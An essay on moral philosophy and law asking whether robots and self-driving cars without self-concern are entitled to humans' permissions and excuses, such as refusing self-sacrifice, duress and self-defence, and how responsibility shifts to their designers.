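Komatsu and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that people sympathise with the human. People can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to throw it, so they forgive a repairman who does nothing. They find it harder to imagine why a robot would hold back. On this account, the gap comes from leniency towards humans and need not reflect any special feature of robots. This explanation fits Mayer and colleagues' finding that giving a car a name and a mind brought people's ratings of it closer to their ratings of human drivers. It fits less well with the first row of the table, where people blamed the human almost as much as the robot for doing nothing and far more for acting.

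None of these explanations covers every result, and more than one may be true. Sympathy could also include self-concern. When people imagine being a driver heading for a wall, they imagine not wanting to die, among other things. When they imagine being the repairman, who is safe, they are more likely to imagine the horror of killing someone. A robot could in principle feel that horror without minding its own destruction.

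### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Ordinary comparisons between humans and robots cannot show whether self-concern matters, because people probably assume that the human wants to live and that the robot does not care. A better experiment would vary self-concern separately from whether the decision-maker is a human or a robot. This would give four versions: a human who wants to survive, a human who does not care, a robot that wants to survive, and a robot that does not care. In each version, the decision-maker would stand safely at the switch, do nothing, and let the miners die.

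The averages in this table are invented. They show how much blame each version would get if blame depended only on self-concern, and how much if it depended only on whether the agent was a human or a robot.

| Decision-maker | Blame if only self-concern matters | Blame if only being human or a robot matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human who wants to go on living | 15 | 15 |
| Human who does not care whether he lives | 25 | 15 |
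| Robot that wants to go on existing | 15 | 25 |
| Robot that does not care whether it exists | 25 | 25 |

The first and last rows are the same in both columns and are probably the cases that the existing stories bring to mind. The middle rows would distinguish between the explanations, but none of the human-robot comparisons described above included them.

The researchers would have to describe the four decision-makers carefully. If only one robot had any desires, people might treat it as more human in general, much as they did the car called Alina. The indifferent robot should therefore want something else just as strongly, such as to see a viaduct finished. All four should understand equally well what the miners' deaths would mean. The indifferent human should not seem ill, because people might excuse him for his illness instead of judging his indifference. Afterwards the researchers should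 ask participants how much they thought the decision-maker wanted to survive, since some people will not believe that a robot wants anything.

Komatsu and colleagues found a gap of 0.36 standard deviations in blame for doing nothing. If self-concern has an effect half that size, 0.18, the experiment would need roughly 970 participants, or a little over 240 for each of the four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.18², or about 484, people on each side of the comparison.

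A second round could put the decision-maker on the left-hand track, where it could save everyone else by dying. If people think a wish to live excuses letting others die, they should put less blame on the two who want to survive than on the two who don't. If that difference appeared only when the decision-maker was in danger, it would suggest that people treat self-concern as an excuse for refusing a sacrifice and not as a condition of being responsible.

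### What survey answers can show about responsibility

Surveys are most relevant to the claim that self-concern is part of the meaning of "responsible". Most participants in these studies were willing to blame a robot, which suggests that the word does not require self-concern.

But participants who blamed the robot may not have thought it was guilty. The researchers asked them to rate how much blame it deserved, and people usually answer the question they are asked. People also blame the weather for a ruined picnic without thinking the rain is guilty. Some participants may have used their ratings to express anger at the company that built the robot, and others may have imagined a robot that wanted to survive, since there was no information in the stories about whether it did.

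People's answers also change with details that cannot matter morally. If a drawing of a humanoid robot changes how much blame people assign for the same decision, at least some of them are making a mistake, unless they take the drawing as evidence about the robot's mind. The same is true if people judge a car differently because it is named Alina, since the name gives it no better reason for hitting a pedestrian. Judgements that change this easily are a poor guide to whether a machine is to blame.

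Even steady and unanimous answers would not settle what people ought to do. Bergmann and colleagues accept that moral conclusions need moral premises as well as facts about what people think or do. They recommend John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. A survey can supply some of those judgements and show how widely people share them, but people may still have good reason to revise judgements that conflict with a principle.

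If the four-way experiment found that people blamed the indifferent robot much less than the robot that wanted to survive, the researchers would need to ask why. If participants thought the indifferent robot did not really understand what it was doing to the miners, their judgment would rest on an assumption that may be false. If they saw no point in blaming something that could not be hurt, they might still accept that it had done wrong and deserved blame. Participants would be treating self-concern itself as a condition of responsibility only if they believed that the robot understood what it was doing and that blaming it would have some point, but still held that its indifference made it blameless.

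## Which permissions and excuses depend on having a life to lose

People make allowances for someone whose life is in danger. They do not insist that a bystander die for strangers, and they pity a driver who swerves into a cyclist to avoid a lorry. A machine that has no life it values may not be entitled to the same allowances. Some of these allowances are permissions, which make an act right or at least not wrong, and others are only excuses. A machine that lacks a permission humans have must meet a stricter standard of conduct than they do, but one that lacks only an excuse must meet the same standard.

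### The permission to refuse a sacrifice

Consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best overall results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, this view would require you to give up your life to save two strangers. You could not even spend an evening watching television if you could do more good by volunteering at a food bank.

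Scheffler (1994), in a revised edition of *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to soften these demands. He starts from Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians expect a man to drop the project he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce more total utility. Scheffler replies that almost every moral theory would require this if things got bad enough. He thinks the real problem is that people care about their projects far more than an impartial observer would, while consequentialists let them act on that care only in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. He therefore adds an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own projects and commitments extra weight.

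In a simplified form, an agent may decline a sacrifice when

M × cost to the agent > benefit to others

Suppose M, the extra weight, is 10, and the bystander on the left-hand track can save five people by dying. He would lose one life, and 10 × 1 is more than 5, so he may decline. He would have to die only if he could save ten people or more. For a robot that loses nothing, the product is 0 however large M is, so the extra weight gives it no permission to decline.

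The formula multiplies only the agent's own losses. The expensive robot would be the railway's loss, so it counts at its ordinary weight, which is small compared with five lives. A permission that ignored the agent's losses would be hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against "satisficing" views, which require people to do only a reasonable amount of good and so can let someone refuse to help even if helping would take no more than pushing a button.

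A fixed M may be too crude. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) objects to Scheffler's account and proposes a prerogative in which values, costs and reasons are not proportional to one another. It does seem odd to apply the same M to a man who refuses to die for nine strangers and a man who refuses to miss his bus so that nine strangers can catch theirs. But varying M with the size of the sacrifice would not help the robot, as long as the permission applies only when the agent would have to sacrifice something.

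### What counts as a cost to a machine

Scheffler bases the prerogative on projects and commitments, so survival has no special place in it. Dying is such a great loss for most people partly because it ends nearly everything they are trying to do. The viaduct robot values its project but not its survival, so its loss from being destroyed would depend on what happened to the project. The losses in this table are invented, with the loss of a human life set at 1. M is 10 and five lives are at stake, so an agent may decline only if its own loss would be more than 0.5.

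| Agent | Cost of being crushed | M × cost | May it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human who values his life | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| A robot that wants nothing and feels nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| A robot that would feel brief pain but does not mind ending | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |
| A robot whose viaduct would collapse without it | 0.6 | 6 | Yes |

Many people will find the last row too generous, since it concerns only a viaduct. They might say that a project should count for less when it isn't tied to anybody's life. But humans have projects like this too, and a woman who had spent thirty years restoring a chapel would lose something serious if she had to let it fall.

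A harder case is a robot that is a moral patient and would enjoy another thirty years of existence but does not want them. Painless destruction would not harm it if harm consists only of frustrated wants, but might harm it as much as death harms a human if harm includes missing out on good things.

Kant's unhappy man seems to have no duty to die for five strangers, which favours counting the goods he would miss by dying. He may be free to refuse because his life could still go well, or because it belongs to him whether or not he values it. On the first explanation, the robot with thirty good years ahead would have the same permission, although it would have little desire to use it. On the second, someone would have to show that the robot had the same authority over itself, which is hard to reconcile with a railway owning it. A robot with neither a good future nor such authority would have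 no permission on either explanation.

Consequentialists have their own reasons for letting people look after themselves, which Scheffler distinguishes from the prerogative. Henry Sidgwick thought that each man knows his own needs better than other people's, and that self-interest makes most people work harder. The first reason might apply to a robot that can detect a crack in its own axle before an engineer could. The second would not apply to a machine that worked just as hard without self-interest. Both are reasons to think that looking after oneself usually produces the best results, so they would not justify a robot in preserving itself while five people died.

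The formula also has a flaw that affects humans. In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Shelly Kagan finds Scheffler's argument inadequate. One difficulty is that the formula doesn't distinguish refusing to help from killing. Suppose a man will drown unless he pushes a stranger off a raft. If he holds back, he loses one life and the stranger keeps one. Since 10 × 1 is more than 1, the formula permits him to push. By the same reasoning, he could push off nine strangers. Most people think he may not push off even one, so defenders of the prerogative need to add a rule against killing. A human who kills to save himself then needs either an excuse or a different kind of permission.

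### Fear and necessity

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant discusses a man who survives a shipwreck by pushing another survivor off a plank. Kant argues that no criminal law could deter him, because the worst a court could threaten is death, and the fear of a death sentence that might come later cannot outweigh the fear of drowning now. Kant concludes that the man is culpable but not punishable. He rejects the saying that necessity has no law, because he holds that no necessity could make a wrong act lawful.

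Suppose a robot without self-concern, rather than the man, pushes the survivor off the plank to keep itself afloat. A court could not deter the robot either, so Kant's reason for sparing the man would also be a reason not to punish the robot. But people feel some sympathy for the man because he was terrified, and they would not have that reason to sympathize with the robot.

In England, a person who commits a crime because someone has threatened her with death or serious injury can plead duress if a sober person of reasonable firmness might also have given in, but she cannot plead it to murder. In 1884, a court also rejected a plea of necessity from the sailors Dudley and Stephens, who had killed a starving cabin boy in a lifeboat and eaten him. The court sentenced them to death, though the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

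Section 35 of the German Criminal Code is more lenient. Someone who breaks the law to avert an otherwise unavoidable danger to life, limb or liberty acts without guilt, although the act remains unlawful. The section does not excuse people who could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it themselves or have a special legal duty to face it. A firefighter may not push past a child to get out of a burning house. A robot that a railway had installed to protect its workers would be in much the same position, even if it could feel fear.

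The German excuse also covers danger to a relative or someone else close to the person who acts, and English courts accept threats against a defendant's family. So the excuse does not strictly depend on self-concern. A father indifferent to his own life can still be terrified for his daughter. If a robot could be devoted to a child in the same way, it might be able to claim the excuse without caring what happened to itself.

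A machine that feels no fear for anyone cannot claim the excuse of duress. The law excuses people under duress because ordinary humans can bear only so much, and nobody can make a human much braver overnight. But engineers decide how well a machine will resist threats. If they built a robot with a terror it could not control, the robot might deserve some leniency for pushing a man off a plank out of fear, but the engineers would have to explain why they had built it that way.

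The act is judged by the same standard even when this excuse is unavailable. Pushing the survivor off the plank is wrong whether a man or a robot does it, but the robot, if it can deserve blame at all, has one fewer excuse.

### Rules chosen in advance

The man on the plank is frightened and has seconds to decide, whereas the people who design a machine usually work in safety. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that the programmers and designers of automated cars have time to get things right, and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. Nobody would excuse an engineer who wrote a lethal rule months before a crash because a driver might have panicked in the moment.

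Roff thinks this picture of a programmer writing down the answer is misleading. A self-driving car is likely to use a method called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car's information about its surroundings is always uncertain, because its sensors have a limited range and a parked van may hide a pedestrian. It estimates how likely various situations are and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. It learns which actions those are through many trials. Roff mentions a team at Carnegie Mellon University that let a drone crash over 11,500 times while it learned to fly. Engineers define the reward and arrange the training, but they do not choose each manoeuvre, and an unfamiliar situation may make the car behave in ways that nobody predicted.

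Roff accepts that the engineers' responsibility for such behaviour may be distant, if they have any. Roff also says that it would be absurd to give the car a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers about the objectives they chose. These claims are consistent because an engineer may be unable to foresee that a particular cyclist will fall in front of a particular car, but she can decide beforehand how much a dented bumper should count against a broken leg. Since she makes that decision in advance, she cannot use panic as an excuse if she gets it wrong.

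### Self-defence

A machine that lacks the permission to kill in self-defence has to meet a stricter standard than a person who has it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin regards this as an advantage. In *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), he argues that military robots can act more cautiously than soldiers because the robots need not protect themselves when unsure of a target.

Suppose a man walks towards a checkpoint at night and ignores an order to stop. There is a 10% chance that he is about to attack, and otherwise he is deaf or confused. If a human guard shoots, there is a 90% chance that he kills someone harmless. If he waits, there is a 10% chance that the man attacks, and the guard may die. Waiting is better even if the guard's life counts as much as the man's, but a frightened guard might shoot anyway, and a court might accept that he honestly believed he was in danger. If a robot guards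 the checkpoint alone, it would have no good reason to shoot, because waiting risks only the robot.

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn asks why soldiers may kill one another when most of them have done nothing to deserve it. He answers that each side puts the other at risk, so each soldier acts in a kind of self-defence. If one side can fight without danger to its own people, that justification starts to fail. Its use of force then looks more like policing, in which officers may not kill people merely for belonging to the opposing side.

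Arkin and Kahn agree that the robot has no life to defend. Arkin infers that it can be a more careful soldier, whereas Kahn's argument suggests that an army of such robots would lose some of its permission to kill. Kahn's argument has limits, because an enemy unit that cannot hurt the robots in front of it may still be shelling a town. Bomber crews and artillery gunners have long killed from relative safety, and the laws of war let them attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat to them. Anyone who accepts those laws needs a reason other than Kahn's to object to the robots.

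Kahn's comparison with policing is useful because police officers have no general licence to kill. They may normally use lethal force only to stop an immediate threat of death or serious injury, and many say that they feared for their own lives. In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro objects to giving police robots the power to decide on lethal force. A robot cannot say that it feared for its life. If a suspect points a gun at it and nobody else is near, it has no one to defend.

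A robot with no life to lose could still defend other people, as the law allows humans to do. When a gunman aims at a hostage, the case for stopping him does not depend on whether the rescuer is in danger. In July 2016, police in Dallas set off explosives on a remotely controlled robot to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. People made that decision and justified it by the danger to others. San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy on lethal police robots in 2022 and withdrew it about a week later after protests. The policy referred to imminent danger to the lives of officers or the public, so an attack on a robot would not have been enough to justify lethal force.

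Armies sometimes want to protect their machines. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many such systems before anyone develops or fields them. It exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as an incoming drone. The exemption does not cover weapons that would attack people for the same purpose, which fits the view that an uncrewed vehicle is worth less than a human attacker's life.

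Defending a machine and defending people can be hard to separate. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a supply convoy travelling from Kuwait into Iraq. Each segment has a lead vehicle with a human crew, followed by four or five driverless trucks. Insurgents have been causing accidents to stop convoys and then ambushing them, so the commander has told the convoy to stop only in an emergency. In a small town, a young man steps out between the trucks. He may be part of an ambush or just crossing the road.

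If the truck behind him had a driver, she could say that she kept going because she feared for her life. A driverless truck has no such reason. If it were travelling alone, it should brake, even if insurgents might then burn it. In the convoy, however, braking could trap the crews ahead and behind in an ambush. The danger to those crews is a reason to keep going, though it may or may not justify the risk of hitting a man who is probably harmless. The truck's designers would have to show that this danger was real, not just that a human driver might have been too frightened to stop.

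### A car that carries someone

A self-driving car has no life of its own to save, but the allowances that people make for self-concern might still seem to apply when it protects its passenger's life.

At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put the people inside first (Nyholm 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). He may have expected customers to like this, since surveys have found that people prefer to ride in cars that protect them. But there was an outcry, and he withdrew the remark, saying that the interviewer had taken it out of context.

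The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* discusses a case that the philosopher Jason Millar invented. A car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. It can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. Millar suggests that buyers should choose their own ethical settings, as patients choose their own treatment. The post's argument goes roughly as follows:

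1. If a human driver keeps going, some people will say that she killed the child unjustly, and others that she had a right not to sacrifice herself.
2. If she swerves and dies, hardly anyone will say that she did wrong.
3. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve.
4. The same reasoning applies to a car, so designers should program it, other things being equal, to kill its user and spare the child.

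The last step is doubtful. As one reader commented below the post, it is not really self-sacrifice if the car chooses to kill you. Swerving is morally safe for the driver because the life she gives up is her own, but a car that swerves kills a passenger who may never have agreed to die, and many people would call that wrong. The same reader asked what the car should do if its passenger were also a child.

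Millar's proposal to let passengers choose their car's setting is no better. Another reader compared it to letting one of two patients who need the same organ decide who gets it. A patient who refuses treatment risks his own life, but a passenger who picks a selfish setting also risks the lives of people on the road, who have no say in it.

The agent-centred prerogative does not settle the matter in the passenger's favour either. Combined with a rule against killing, it would let her refuse to die for others, but not run over a child to stay alive. Thomson thinks that a human driver must kill himself if that is the only way to avoid killing someone else. Car makers might reply that they owe their customers special protection, as a bodyguard owes his client. But although a bodyguard may shield his client before a stranger, he may not throw the stranger in front of a bullet to save his client.

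Real crashes involve chances, and most of the argument is about how to distribute them. Nyholm names this as one of the main differences between real crashes and trolley cases, in which everyone knows exactly who will die. Suppose that hitting the wall would kill the passenger 10% of the time, because the car has airbags, and that carrying on would kill the child 80% of the time. If the car gives the passenger's life k times the weight of the child's, it will carry on only when

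k × 0.1 > 0.8

which means that k has to be more than 8. A small preference for the passenger would not be enough. A car that always put its passenger first, as von Hugo described, would carry on however small the risk to her, and this is much harder to defend than giving her some priority when the chances are close.

Some philosophers think such choices will rarely arise. Rebecca Davnall argues that a properly working car will always do best to brake hard instead of swerving. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car travelling too fast to avoid a crash will have too little time to make a meaningful choice. Geoff Keeling answers that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and can help people work out their priorities even if they never happen. Nyholm, who recounts all three views, favours using trolley cases alongside other methods.

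### Who should bear the danger

In the Moral Machine project, researchers showed millions of people cartoons of unavoidable crashes and asked whom a self-driving car should kill. They argue that ethicists' rules will be useless if the public rejects them and refuses to use the cars. According to Nyholm, John Harris objects that societies should settle questions of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. Harris also objects to letting machines select people and, in effect, condemn them to death.

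Harris's first objection is a good reason not to turn survey answers directly into rules. His second is weaker. Designers can avoid choosing victims by age or sex, but they still have to decide how the car will behave, and even a car designed to brake in a straight line may kill someone.

In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (2018), the criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila starts from the law on when a harmful act is justified. He rejects adding up lives and asks who is legally bound to put up with the danger. If a falling rock threatens the people in a car, the danger is theirs, and the car may not escape by driving into an uninvolved person on the pavement. Nyholm reports a related idea from Antti Kauppinen and Kamm, that whoever is at fault for a dangerous situation may have to bear more of the risk. This would count against a cyclist who jumped a red light, and it might count against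 someone who stepped out on purpose to make a car swerve, a possibility the Oxford Uehiro Centre also raises. It would not count against the child at the tunnel, who is too young to be at fault.

In 2017 a German government ethics commission recommended that automated cars accept damage to property or animals if this would prevent injury to people. It also said that the cars should not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition, and that those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

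German law does not settle whether the passenger or the child at the tunnel should survive. It is much clearer about a car with nobody inside, because the car is property. If an empty delivery van is heading for a pedestrian and can save her only by driving into a wall, it should hit the wall. The commission's objection to expecting people to sacrifice themselves does not apply, so for a machine with no passenger, German law gives much the same result as the formula with a cost of zero.

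### Whom the stricter standard binds

A strict standard for an empty van can make sense even if the van is not a moral agent, and so has no duties to break and cannot be blamed. When engineers say that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes, they mean that its builders must make it strong enough, not that the bridge has a duty. Likewise, saying that an empty van must hit the wall means that its makers and operators must ensure that it does, as far as they can.

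In an American case involving a much simpler machine, the owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa, tired of break-ins, set a shotgun to fire when anyone opened the bedroom door. It badly wounded a trespasser called Katko in the leg. In 1971 the state's supreme court upheld an award of damages against the owners. It held that people may not use such a device to inflict serious injury that they would have had no right to inflict in person. The owners might have had a right to shoot a violent intruder who threatened them at home, but nobody was in the house, and the gun was protecting only old bottles and furniture.

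St Amant and colleagues divide responsibility for the convoy similarly. They argue that today's robots are not moral agents, since nothing matters to them, and they quote Arkin's remark that "the robot is off the hook regarding responsibility." In one version of their story, a driverless truck hits the young man and then stops. They trace responsibility to the people who planned the operation, built or tested the truck, or designed the procedures and training for working with it. To be accountable, a person must have been able to foresee the moral risks of the truck's behaviour and consider a safer alternative.

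These conditions protect people from unlimited blame. If a sudden dust storm hid the young man from the truck's sensors, perhaps nobody is accountable. If the weather was as expected and the truck still failed to detect him, those who set up the operation are accountable. If the designers knew that the sensors were poor at spotting pedestrians and did not tell the commander, the designers are accountable too.

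Placing the standard on designers also makes sense of why engineers change the software in every truck of the same type after one fails. St Amant and colleagues find this practice puzzling if the trucks are moral agents, because it resembles blaming people for what they would have done in someone else's place. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to placing the standard on designers. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most of what the car does while driving itself.

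The "careful and competent" standard is based on human behaviour, and for some acts it is too low for machines. A careful human driver may refuse to die for a stranger, and a competent guard may shoot too soon because he is afraid. An empty van or an unaccompanied robot guard has no life of its own to lose and feels no fear, so its makers should not copy this behaviour merely because people forgive it in humans.

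There may be other reasons for a machine to protect itself. If every driverless truck stopped whenever someone stepped into the road, thieves would soon learn to stop trucks this way. A rescue robot that destroyed itself to help the first person it met could not help the next ten. Designers can take these effects into account because they fall on other people, but they should not multiply them by M as though the machine had a life of its own to protect.

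A machine that was a moral agent could share the blame with its makers. If the robot on the left-hand track understood what would happen to the five workers, had nothing to lose, and let them die anyway, it would have acted worse than a frightened man who did the same. If it understood nothing and had only followed a setting to avoid damage, the workers' families should complain to whoever chose the setting, and the railway could not defend itself by saying that most people would have been afraid to die.
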